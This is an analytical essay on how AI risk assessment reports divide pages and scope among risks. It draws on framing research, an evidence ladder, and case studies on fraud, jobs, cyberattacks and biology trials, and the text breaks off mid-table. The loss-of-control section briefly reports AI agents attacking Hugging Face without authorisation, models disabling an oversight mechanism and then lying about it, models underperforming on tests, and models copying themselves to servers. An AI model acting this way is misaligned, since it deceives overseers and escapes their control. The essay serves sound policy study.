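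Governments do have to divide some fixed resources, such as research money and staff. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, found that the way options were grouped affected how people divided money among beneficiaries and what they chose to consume. In one study of this kind, people chose sweets from three bowls holding four types of sweet between them, and tended to spread their choices across the bowls. Ding and Feldman mention one successful replication of that work and one failed attempt. They also describe an experiment in which researchers grouped candidates by a characteristic, and experienced recruiters then picked a set that varied more on that characteristic.

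The 2026 Safety Report shows how much grouping could affect spending. Its groups on malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks contain four, two and two sections. Suppose a ministry with no strong views has £24 million for research on AI risks and ignores page counts when dividing it. If officials divide the money equally among the groups and then within them, malicious use gets £8 million and loss of control £4 million. If they divide it equally among the sections, malicious use gets £12 million and loss of control £3 million. These differences are the upper end of what grouping could produce, because real ministries have strong views and existing programmes, and Fox and colleagues found weaker effects among people with relevant experience or firm preferences.

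The length of a report's discussion of a risk might affect how important readers think the risk is through agenda-setting, in which heavy news coverage makes people regard an issue as important even when it doesn't change their opinions about it. The idea applies only partly to reports, because people see news repeatedly and from many outlets, whereas an official may open a report once. Even for news, cause and effect are hard to separate, because editors cover what their audience already cares about.

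In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) found that people overestimate deaths from rare causes and underestimate deaths from common ones. People also exaggerate some specific causes, whatever their true frequency. Two members of the team, Combs and Slovic, later linked this exaggeration to disproportionate newspaper coverage. Coverage may shape people's judgement, but both could also reflect what people find frightening.

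A hurried reader might also assume that experts would not write ten pages about a weak case, and so take a long section as a sign of a strong one. This is plausible, especially for someone who reads little beyond the contents page. The fault tree experiment is some evidence against it, because added detail had only a small effect there. Readers who go past the heading may also find doubts in a long section, which would make the case seem weaker.

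### Whether one worry crowds out another

The most direct evidence on attention comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). It reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total, mostly Americans, plus 1,500 in the UK. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. In the first and third experiments, participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes. In the second and third, they rated how likely the outcomes were and how large their impact would be.

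The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, although the 0.12-point increase was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

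One result did point towards distraction. In the second study, the existential headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, though the corrected p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The larger third study found a difference of 0.11 points in the other direction, which could easily be chance. The experiments are therefore good evidence against a large and consistent distraction effect on individuals, but they don't rule out a small effect on how serious immediate harms seem.

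*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary sympathetic to the safety side, draws the stronger conclusion from the study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

Her caution is justified, partly because of how the experiments measured concern. Participants could rate every harm as serious, so they never had to choose between harms as a minister with one bill to introduce would. The questionnaire also named the immediate harms, which reminded people of them just after they had read about extinction. An official who finishes a long section on loss of control gets no such reminder. The experiments also cannot show how years of coverage affect a person's priorities, because participants read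 only five headlines, once, and answered questions immediately afterwards.

Institutions may also behave differently from individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) says the study's result is evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals but doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The paper discusses the result alongside work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Their argument is about who sets the agenda, so an experiment on individual readers can't refute it.

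In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern about AI rises when the message is about nearby harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They argue that messages about extinction have not led to sustained public action. Several of them work for organisations that campaign on AI, so they have a practical interest in finding messages that work, but their conclusion fits the ratings that Hoes and Gilardi collected. A report that gives equal space to job losses and loss of control may therefore leave readers more concerned about job losses.

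### How far this applies to officials

No one in these experiments read an assessment report. The participants most like officials were the doctors, mechanics and decision analysts, and their results suggest that professional training doesn't remove the effects of how someone else arranges a list. Knowledge of the subject does weaken the tendency to assign equal shares, but officials often ask for a report because they lack that knowledge, which probably makes them more susceptible when they start reading. However, a report supplies evidence and reasons, unlike a list of diagnoses, so someone who reads a section in full has much more to go on than its heading. The effects are probably strongest among people who read only the contents page and the summary, as many senior officials may do.

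The effects of longer exposure are harder to study than those of headlines. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard event before and after a talk arguing that AI poses an existential risk. About 180 people attended, but only some completed the surveys. Those who did had chosen an event with a provocative title, and they may have felt some pressure to report higher estimates afterwards. Changes in their answers would therefore be weak evidence of how a civil servant responds to reading a risk assessment.

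Random assignment avoids some of these problems. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts to one of four short readings, including a piece by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a *Wired* article that doesn't mention existential risk. The readings differ in author, argument and tone, so the study can't isolate the effect of length.

A researcher could adapt the fault tree experiment by giving officials one of three versions of the same risk chapter. The first would be the original, and the second would halve the length of the section on loss of control but keep every finding and every expression of doubt. The third would keep the full text but split that section under four headings. The officials would estimate the probability of each risk and divide a fixed budget among the risks. A week later, they would list from memory the AI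 risks they would raise with a minister, which would test attention without reminding them of any risk. If the fault tree results hold for reports, splitting the section should change the answers more than shortening it.

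## Sorting AI risks by how well they are documented

People who argue about assessment reports often divide the risks into harms that have happened and speculation. This division probably influences readers, if they respond to how someone else divides a list. It fits the evidence badly, because most of the disputed risks have parts that people have recorded and parts that they have only inferred. A scale with several steps describes these risks better.

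### A ladder of evidence

The ladder below has five rungs. A claim belongs on the highest rung that the evidence for that particular claim reaches.

| Rung | What exists | A claim on this rung in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Argument only | Reasoning from theory or trends | AI systems escape human control for good |
| Laboratory demonstration | Researchers have produced the behaviour or capability under controlled conditions | AI systems help novices solve biology problems relevant to making a virus |
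| Isolated incidents | It has happened outside a test, once or a few times | AI agents break into a company's systems without authorisation |
| Repeated incidents without prevalence data | It has happened many times, but nobody knows how often or how much damage it does | Criminals use cloned voices to trick people into sending money |
| Measured prevalence and severity | Researchers have counted how common the harm is and how bad | A particular hiring system rejects qualified women more often than equally qualified men |

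The claims have to be specific, because a heading such as "cyberattacks" covers some claims that are much better documented than others. If a criminal uses a chatbot to write a deceptive email, that is evidence about deceptive emails but little evidence about whether AI could shut down a power grid.

The ladder also doesn't show whether AI caused a harm. Researchers may measure a harm precisely without knowing this, so each placement needs a separate note on cause. Bengio and colleagues do something similar for cyberattacks, reporting whether each type became more common between 2024 and 2025 and separately judging how far AI contributed. They think AI very likely contributed to phishing and deepfakes, but was probably secondary to other factors in data and password theft.

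A higher rung doesn't mean better research. A careful randomised trial can count as a laboratory demonstration, while several news stories count as repeated incidents. Laboratory evidence can also point against a risk, so a panel should record both a study's type and its findings. Whether risks on higher rungs should get more pages is a separate question.

### Fraud and fake intimate images

Criminals are known to use AI for fraud. Bengio and colleagues describe executives who authorised transfers of millions to fraudsters, and ordinary people who sent smaller sums to impostors posing as a loved one. A database run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, shows a significant rise since 2021 in reported incidents involving AI-generated content. But reports can rise because of more crime, more press interest or better detection, and many victims don't report fraud because they are embarrassed.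 AI fraud therefore belongs in the category of repeated incidents without prevalence data.

The record on fake intimate images is slightly better. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2%, or roughly 350 people, said that someone had made such images of them without consent. This is an estimate of prevalence, although respondents could only report images they knew about. Other figures are less useful. One study found that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic, which shows what people mostly use the technology for, but the number of victims can't be estimated from it without a total. In Britain, 15% of adults say they have seen deepfake pornography. This measures exposure, and could reflect a few widely shared images or many obscure ones.

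### Discrimination

Researchers can measure discrimination by individual AI systems well but struggle to estimate the total. They can give a hiring system two applications that differ only in the applicant's name, or compare how often a face recognition system misidentifies people from different groups. Repeating such a test enough times gives an error rate for that system, which belongs in the best-documented category.

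The rate applies to one version of one system in one use. To estimate the total harm, the researcher would also need to know how many employers use the system, how often they follow its recommendations, and whom they would have hired without it. Developers also change their models, so a precise result may describe software that nobody uses any more. These limits are compatible with the UN Panel's description of the evidence as growing. There are good measurements of particular systems, but it is harder to establish that AI makes hiring or lending less fair across a whole country.

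### Jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses American payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, up to June 2026. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI is now 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed occupations.

The 19% figure compares employment in the more exposed occupations with employment in the others, so it doesn't mean that 19% of the exposed jobs have disappeared. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of this age group fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, which is 19% below 1. Close to half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations.

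The gap has also widened by four percentage points since July 2025, rather than the six obtained by comparing the headline figures. The first version of the study, with data to July 2025, reported a 13% decline from a statistical model that adjusted for shocks to individual firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now emphasise a simpler comparison, by which the gap was already 15% in July 2025.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no widespread job losses, so their results conflict less than they seem to with the Danish data that the UN Panel cites, which show almost no effect. Total employment in their sample rose by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4%. Experienced workers show no gap comparable to the one for young workers. An effect limited to people starting their careers could almost disappear in an average across the whole workforce, although differences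 between the two countries might also explain why the results differ.

The cause is harder to establish. Economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked, and that the declines are concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to replace human tasks. They also acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they account for the education that different occupations require, that some of it began before ChatGPT, and that it is larger in their sample than in national surveys. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, says that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the US and the UK, beginning in 2022. That timing slightly weakens the AI explanation, since ChatGPT appeared only near the end of that year.

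The gap belongs in the best-documented category because Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured it in millions of payroll records. Whether AI caused it remains open, and they do not claim to have estimated AI's effect.

### Cyberattacks

AI-assisted cyberattacks have quickly become better documented. In 2024, the recorded uses of AI were mainly deceptive. According to a threat report that Bengio and colleagues quote, attackers increasingly adopted generative AI that year, especially for social engineering (tricking people into giving away money or access). The use of AI to do much of the technical work of a break-in was still largely hypothetical.

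During 2025, AI developers increasingly reported that attackers, some linked to states, were using their models to study software weaknesses and write malicious code. In November, one developer reported that a group had automated 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. When Bengio and colleagues published their report in February 2026, nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a whole attack by itself in the real world. That probably stopped being true in July, with the attack on Hugging Face.

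AI-assisted attacks now count as repeated incidents, but nobody knows how common they are. Much of the evidence comes from AI companies watching their own users, and these companies can't see an attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer. Security firms have reported sharp increases in some kinds of attack, including an 87% rise in ransomware and other destructive attacks. Bengio and colleagues warn that such increases could be due to AI, better detection or unrelated causes.

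Attacks by AI agents acting largely on their own belong one level lower, among isolated incidents. An AI-led attack that cut off a country's electricity would have to be ranked separately, and neither criminals' use of chatbots nor the attack on Hugging Face is evidence that one has happened.

### Biological weapons

A randomised trial has tested part of a risk often called speculative, that of a novice making a biological weapon with AI's help. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally catch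 dangerous requests switched off.

Four of the 77 people in the AI group completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. But success was much rarer than the researchers had planned for. They had assumed rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rate they actually saw in the internet group, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. One or two lucky participants could have swung the result, as the trial team explains in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

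The other results weakly suggest that AI helped. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the internet group. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that these models did not help novices enormously, but weak evidence about whether they helped a little. It was still a large improvement on earlier laboratory studies, two of which had eight and ten participants, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

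AI has made a much larger difference when novices only had to produce answers or written plans. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. In tests in a real laboratory, the UK's AI Security Institute found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

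Part of the explanation is that laboratory work takes manual skill. Participants in both groups of Hong and colleagues' study rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Bad advice also seems to have mattered. The research groups SecureBio and RAND analysed the participants' chats and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire.

Some AI developers have taken precautions against dangers their tests had not confirmed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 under stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models. Its tests had not shown that the model crossed the company's danger threshold, but Anthropic could not rule out that further tests would. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also took precautions with some of their models that year. The companies acted because they could not rule out a risk, so these decisions don't count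 as incidents or as evidence that anyone received dangerous help.

The AI group in the trial used models from the same Opus 4 series, so the result bears directly on Anthropic's decision. It doesn't show that the decision was wrong, because Anthropic wanted to be able to rule out meaningful help to novices, and a trial with so few successes can't rule that out either.

Newer models may also perform differently, and there is little evidence about them. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which the developer compared how much two recent models helped novices plan the reconstruction of a virus. The trial was small and involved no laboratory work, and its results were not statistically significant.

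Laboratory studies have thus solidly demonstrated that AI can help with written and computer-based tasks, but their evidence on physical work is inconclusive. The full scenario, in which a novice goes on to make and release a weapon, still rests on argument, as does a more extreme version in which an AI agent starts the project itself. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* states that there is no public evidence of any such case.

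### Loss of control

The attack on Hugging Face counts as an incident rather than a laboratory demonstration because the company was real, even though the agents that attacked it were under evaluation. Earlier evidence of AI systems working against human oversight came mostly from staged tests. In one test that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers told models to pursue a goal at all costs. The models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done.

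Lasting loss of control would require much more than an unauthorised attack. Splitting the scenario into separate claims makes it easier to see how much evidence there is for each.

| Claim | Highest rung | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents attack outsiders without authorisation | Isolated incidents | The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 |
| AI systems behave differently when they detect a test | Laboratory demonstration | Models have scored lower on tests after being told that high scores would restrict their use |
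| AI systems copy themselves to keep running | Laboratory demonstration, with important steps missing | A model copied what it had been told was its own code to new servers |
| Nobody can regain control | Argument only | No recorded case |

The evidence on copying is weaker than it may sound. In tests before December 2025, models could not reliably complete some of the necessary steps, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent computing power. Later models may do better, but the attack on Hugging Face doesn't show whether they can complete every step, because people halted the agents.

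Showing each of these abilities separately wouldn't show that a system can combine them, as the scenario requires, over a long period and against people trying to stop it. The scenario's claims sit at three different levels of evidence, so a panel that calls the whole scenario either "documented" or "speculative" would mislead its readers about part of it.

### Why labels need a date and a rule for revision

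A harm that people call present can be less certain than one they call speculative. "Present" refers to when a harm is supposed to occur, but people easily mistake it for a statement of confidence. Assessments usually list lost jobs among the present harms and AI agents acting against human wishes among the speculative ones. Yet by late 2026, there was stronger evidence that agents had attacked an outside company than that AI had cost young Americans jobs. There was also stronger evidence that AI helps novices answer difficult biology questions than there was about how much money people lose to AI-enabled fraud.

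Labels also go out of date. Bengio and colleagues drew on evidence published before December 2025. They cited one study in which AI had given substantial help with tasks related to biological weapons, and mentioned another, partly funded by an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, that had not yet reported results. The second study was probably the trial by Hong and colleagues, which the Forum helped to fund and which came out later in February. Within weeks of publication, the section on biological risks lacked the largest laboratory trial on its subject, and an official who read it that summer could not have known this from the text.

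A panel could deal with this by publishing a short record for each claim, listing its exact wording, its rung, the date of the latest evidence, the panel's confidence that AI was the cause, and the evidence that would change the placement. Fraud would move up if a national crime survey measured AI-enabled fraud and the resulting losses in a representative sample. A larger trial that found a clear benefit to novices would strengthen the biological evidence but leave it on the laboratory rung, since only a real attempt would move it higher.

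The panel should also revise a risk's placement downwards when the evidence for it weakens. If young workers in exposed jobs fared no worse at firms that adopted AI than at similar firms that did not, the panel should lower its confidence that AI explains the American gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think such comparisons are promising, but caution that firms choose whether to adopt AI, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Incidents can also turn out to be less than they first seemed, so if the only account of one comes from the company involved, the panel should treat its placement as provisional until someone independent has checked the account.

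The panel also has to decide when to revise its placements. Updating all of them in each annual edition is the minimum, but a statement about cyberattacks can be out of date in five months. The panel could also commit to issuing a correction whenever a new incident or study contradicts a published placement. The UN Panel's thematic briefs would suit this purpose. It published its brief on loss of control in September, about two months after the attack on Hugging Face, whereas its next full report is not due until 2027.

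## Deciding which risks the report covers

A panel can grade the evidence only for risks it has decided to cover. A risk outside the scope gets no pages, however serious or well documented it is, so the choice of scope affects how the report divides its space more than any later decision about section length.

Every panel has to leave out some risks. By 2025 the MIT AI Risk Repository had grown to 1,600 entries, as Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the UN University noted in Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025). But readers can underestimate the risks a report omits, as people did with the shortened fault tree. An official who finds no section on bias may conclude that the experts consider it a minor problem, when they may have left it to somebody else.

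### What the 2026 Safety Report dropped and kept

The clearest case is the second full edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio writes in his foreword that the team narrowed the report's scope "following extensive consultation", but he doesn't say whom they consulted. The report now focuses on "emerging risks", which it defines as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. According to a footnote, the 2025 edition also addressed issues "such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy, and copyright".

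That list omits two other sections the edition dropped, on the global divide in AI and on market concentration. The Indian government showcased the edition at its summit, and Ashwini Vaishnaw, its minister responsible for information technology, wrote a foreword. He says in it that for India and the Global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion and to fair access to data and computing power. Much of that falls under the global divide, the subject of one of the dropped sections.

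Bengio and colleagues say that some of the "emerging" risks are already causing documented harms. They kept sections on fraud and other criminal uses of AI-generated content, cyberattacks, unreliable systems and jobs. They also added one on human autonomy, partly because early evidence suggests that relying on AI tools weakens critical thinking. The criticism that the team swapped present harms for future catastrophes has some merit for discrimination and privacy, but is wrong about fraud and jobs.

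This list would be hard to predict from the definition. Bias affects the newest models as well as older ones, and developers need large amounts of electricity to train and run frontier systems, while fraudsters can often clone a voice with software that is well behind the frontier. A better test might be whether a risk gets worse as models become more capable. That would explain why fraud, cyberattacks and biological weapons stayed in, but not why environmental damage lost its section, since it arguably gets worse too as developers keep using more computing power.

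### The three reasons for the narrowing

Bengio and colleagues cite the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the 2023 summit. It says that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI", and mentions misuse, problems of control and cybersecurity. The declaration permits a narrow report but is weak support for one, because it also recognises effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. The 2025 edition grew out of the same summit and covered both groups of risks.

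They also argue that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is high, because officials there find it hardest to decide whether to act or wait. This is a better reason, because ministries can learn about discriminatory hiring software from a large research literature and from lawyers who have handled such cases, but few employ anyone who can judge a claim about loss of control.

Uncertainty doesn't explain the choices, though. Bengio and colleagues say that harms from AI-generated media now have robust empirical evidence, yet they kept the section on those harms. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists AI's use of energy, water and minerals among the subjects on which it cannot draw confident conclusions, because nobody measures them in a standard way across the life of an AI system. By the uncertainty argument, the environment should have stayed in. A panel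 that followed the argument strictly would also drop a risk once researchers understood it well, which would be strange.

The remaining reason is that the narrower report complements broader assessments, including the UN Panel's. This works only if those assessments are available when readers need them. The UN Panel had published nothing when the Safety Report came out in February 2026, and its preliminary report followed five months later. The Safety Report's planning phase ran from February to July 2025, but the General Assembly did not set up the Panel until the end of August. If the team settled the report's scope during planning, it was relying on a body whose mandate governments were still negotiating.

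The team could reasonably expect the Panel to be created, since governments had committed to it in September 2024. Even so, for five months neither series had a current assessment of bias, privacy or environmental damage. An official who wanted one had to go back to the 2025 edition and read a footnote to learn that it covered these risks.

### What the UN Panel may and may not cover

The UN Panel has a much wider remit. The UN General Assembly asked it to assess the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI, without listing any particular risks. The Panel organises its findings into seven domains:

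- the science of AI and where the technology is heading
- its uses in fields such as medicine, farming, teaching and research
- its effects on the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- democracy, human rights and the quality of public information
- the flourishing of cultures and individuals, personal autonomy and the safety of children
- how people manage and govern AI, and how reliable it is

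These domains, which do not appear in the resolution, resemble the topics it sets for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the annual meeting of governments and others where the Panel presents its report. Those topics include safe and trustworthy systems, gaps in countries' capacity, human rights, and the social, economic, cultural and linguistic effects of AI. The Panel also says it will take the Dialogue's outcomes into account and is ready to take on new tasks from member states, so governments can influence its scope without approving its text.

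Military AI is the only subject that governments ruled out, and they widened the exclusion during negotiations. In the UN General Assembly's second draft of the resolution, "non-military" described only the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which governments had decided to create the Panel. The third draft, of 24 June 2025, applied the limit to the resolution itself. The fourth draft, of 17 July, extended it to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, and that wording stayed in the final text. The exclusion therefore came from negotiation, not from a scientific judgement that military AI matters less.

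According to section 4.2 of its preliminary report, the Panel doesn't address military applications or lethal autonomous weapons, and it treats the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies as outside its mandate "to the extent that they concern military domain". The Panel can therefore assess whether AI helps a terrorist group make a pathogen, but not whether it helps an army do so, although the same model might help both. Presumably it can't assess loss of control over a military system either.

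Section 4.2 states clearly what is missing and which rule excludes it, but it comes late, on the second-to-last page before the references. The executive summary says that the Panel doesn't aim to cover every risk, but doesn't mention the military exclusion. Someone who reads only the summary could conclude that the Panel isn't concerned about autonomous weapons.

### How well the two reports fit together

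The two scopes overlap a good deal, and they also leave gaps.

| Subject | 2026 Safety Report | UN Panel's preliminary report |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Own section | Part of the domain on security, systems and the environment |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Own section | Covered, except for military matters |
| Jobs | Own section | Part of the economic domain |
| Human autonomy | Own section | Part of the domain on flourishing, autonomy and child safety |
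| Bias | No section | Covered in several places |
| Environment | No section | Part of the same domain as loss of control; a brief is planned |
| Child safety | No section | Part of the same domain as autonomy; a brief is planned |
| Copyright | No section | Not named in any domain |
| Military uses | No section | Outside the mandate |

The Safety Report leaves several subjects to the UN Panel, but the Panel also covers frontier risks in its preliminary report and devoted its first thematic brief to loss of control. An official who reads both series will therefore find loss of control assessed by two groups of experts and bias by only one.

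A subject handed over to another report may not get the same depth there. The environment had the longest risk section in the 2025 Safety Report but gets only part of a three-page domain in the UN report. The planned brief or the comprehensive report in 2027 may make up for this.

Copyright has fared worst. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a broadly admiring commentary, says that copyright and creators' rights, liability for damage done by AI agents, and the politics of chip supply all need deeper study. The Panel has named none of these as topics for future briefs, although it says its list isn't exhaustive. There is a case for leaving copyright out of both series. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, a commentary on the OECD's AI policy site, suggests that regional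 legal systems may be better placed to deal with it. If either panel agrees, it should say so, so that readers know the omission is deliberate.

A report can also list bias among its subjects but say little about the systems in which bias is best documented. Much of the evidence on discrimination comes from systems built for one task, such as recognising faces or screening job applicants. The Safety Report covers only general-purpose AI, and the UN Panel says such systems are the main topic of its preliminary report too.

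### One comprehensive report or two specialised ones

The idea of dividing the work is older than the UN Panel. In July 2024, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative held a workshop on how the world should assess AI's risks. The resulting paper, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), argued that no single institution could assess them alone.

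The first difficulty Pouget and colleagues raised was scope. A report confined to advanced AI would implicitly make those risks the world's top priority and frustrate countries that worry more about missing out on the technology's benefits. The researchers thought these countries, including China and France, might make up much of the world. Ireland's representative had already dissented from the 2024 interim Safety Report because of its "excessively negative" tone. A wider report would please more governments, but it would take longer and give them more to disagree about, and the UK or the US might complain that the panel was diluting the discussion of risk.

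They therefore proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad one every few years, with governments closely involved in the drafting, as they are at the IPCC. Independent scientists at another institution would write a narrow report on advanced AI at least once a year, drawing on company data and research that had not yet been peer reviewed. These scientists could discuss uncertain future scenarios without governments negotiating each sentence.

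Two of the paper's 24 contributors, Kwan Yee Ng and Scott Singer, later joined the writing group for the 2026 Safety Report, so the paper's case for keeping a separate report on advanced AI may be partly self-interested. Its argument about expertise is still sound. A forty-member panel that covers crop forecasting, children's toys and cyberattacks will have few members who can check a claim about any one of them, and little time to spend on each.

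The UN Panel that governments created matches the proposal in scope but not in method. Its scientists report every year, and governments don't approve the text. Pouget and colleagues had warned against a scientist-led UN process, which they thought might dilute the content on AI risks and still fail to win the political backing that comes from involving governments. The Panel's attention to loss of control suggests the fear of dilution was overdone, at least so far, but it is too early to judge the political backing.

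The main drawback of specialised reports is that nobody compares the risks across them. If the Safety Report team considers loss of control serious and the UN Panel considers discrimination serious, a minister with one budget still doesn't know which deserves more money. This drawback is easy to exaggerate, because a comprehensive report doesn't necessarily compare the risks either. The Safety Report's 2025 edition had sections on thirteen risks but didn't rank them. Its contents page did list them all, so an official who came to read about cyberattacks would at least see that the report also covered bias and privacy.

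The arrangement also depends on people reading both reports, which many probably won't do. The Safety Report goes first to the governments that attend AI summits, while the UN Panel reports to all 193 member states, many of which have had no part in the summits. Each audience could easily treat the report it receives as a complete account of the risks.

Dropping a subject between editions of a report also prevents readers from tracking that subject over time. For example, they can't use the 2025 and 2026 Safety Reports to see whether the evidence on bias got better or worse. Fournier-Tombs argued that the UN Panel needs a method it can repeat each year, because otherwise nobody can tell whether policies are reducing the risks.

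On balance, two reports seem better than one, mainly because frontier risks change too fast for a panel covering seven domains to track closely. But this holds only if each panel prominently tells its readers what the other covers. Pouget and colleagues recommended coordinating the two processes through formal agreements, observers and shared advisers, but warned that too close a connection could slow the independent report or compromise its findings. The panels already share a chair and several experts. A shared one-page list of risks, showing which series covers each and how recent its evidence is, would take little work and wouldn't require the panels to agree on any finding.

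### Settling the outline in public

Neither AI panel has published a plan, made before writing began, for how many pages each subject would get. The IPCC comes close to doing so. For its special report on 1.5 °C of warming, 85 experts met in Geneva in August 2016 to draft an outline. The IPCC's web page about the preparations, *Special Report on the impacts of global warming of 1.5ºC*, says the participants agreed unanimously, after "intense discussion", on the chapter titles, their order and an indicative number of pages for each section.

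The IPCC (2016) then put the proposal, with the suggested page numbers, to governments at a meeting in Bangkok that October. People could see the outline before anyone had written the report, so they could object to how it divided the space. Climate Analytics' *The IPCC’s 1.5°C Special Report* pointed out that only one of the six proposed chapters covered the impacts of warming, although impacts were central to the request that had led to the report. It called the meeting crucial for small island states and the least developed countries.

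Governments approved the outline "with some amendments", according to *Scientists on priorities for IPCC's special report on 1.5C* (McSweeney and Pearce, 2016). In its decision, the IPCC told the writers to treat the bullet points under each chapter as indicative, not binding, and to take account of the available literature. Governments still approve outlines, and have agreed those for the main volumes of the next assessment (IPCC, *Decision 8 Working Group Outlines*, 2025).

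An AI panel shouldn't copy the whole IPCC procedure. Pouget and colleagues say an IPCC assessment usually takes five to seven years, and most of what the AI panels wrote in 2026 would be useless after that long. Governments could also use their power over an outline to remove subjects that embarrass them. The negotiations over the UN Panel's mandate show how easily an exclusion can grow.

Publishing the plan early is the useful part. A panel could post a draft outline with a page range for each risk, take comments for a few weeks, and then publish the final version with its reasons for accepting or rejecting the main requests. The scientists would still make the final decision. Pouget and colleagues suggested something similar for the independent report, in which policymakers might endorse the scope of the questions but not the answers. The page ranges would have to be loose, because a subject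 may need more pages halfway through the year after an incident like the attack on Hugging Face.

### What a scope statement should disclose

A panel that doesn't publish its outline in advance can still explain its scope when the report comes out. The explanation belongs in the executive summary, since many officials read little else. It should answer these questions:

- What rule decides whether a risk is in or out? An outsider should be able to apply the rule to a new risk and usually get the panel's answer.
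- Which subjects has the panel dropped since the last edition, and why each one? The list should be complete.
- Did the panel choose each exclusion, or did its mandate impose it?
- Does leaving a risk out mean that the panel considers it small?
- Where can readers find a current assessment of each missing risk? If none exists yet, the panel should say so.
- Who settled the scope, when, and after consulting whom?

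None of the reasons that Bengio and colleagues give for the narrowing is that the omitted risks are less serious. If that reflects the team's view, the summary of the 2026 edition could have included a paragraph such as this:

> This edition has no sections on bias, environmental impacts, privacy, copyright, the global divide in AI or market concentration. We left them out to study frontier risks in more depth, not because we consider them minor. We expect the UN Panel to assess most of them, but it has not yet published a report. Until it does, readers can find these topics in our 2025 edition.

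That takes about sixty words, and an official who read nothing else would know that the missing subjects were missing by design.

The statement also needs updating with each edition, because the UN Panel's plans can change. The second Global Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, according to Fudan University, and the Panel will probably present its first comprehensive report there. From September 2027, the General Assembly may reconsider the Panel's terms of reference as part of a review of the Global Digital Compact. Governments could then widen or narrow the Panel's scope, or end its work. The Safety Report team does not appear to have announced the scope of a third edition. If the team keeps the narrower scope, it will need to check that someone else still covers the risks it leaves out.

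## Weighting risks by strength of evidence

After a panel settles its scope, it must still decide how much to write about each risk. One simple rule is to give more space to better-established harms. Critics on the ethics side are asking for something like this.

Suppose a panel allocates pages by strength of evidence. It scores each risk from 1 (argument only) to 5 (measured prevalence and severity), then divides 51 pages, the length of the risk chapter in the 2026 Safety Report, among the risks in proportion to their scores.

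| Risk | Claim that the panel scores | Score | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
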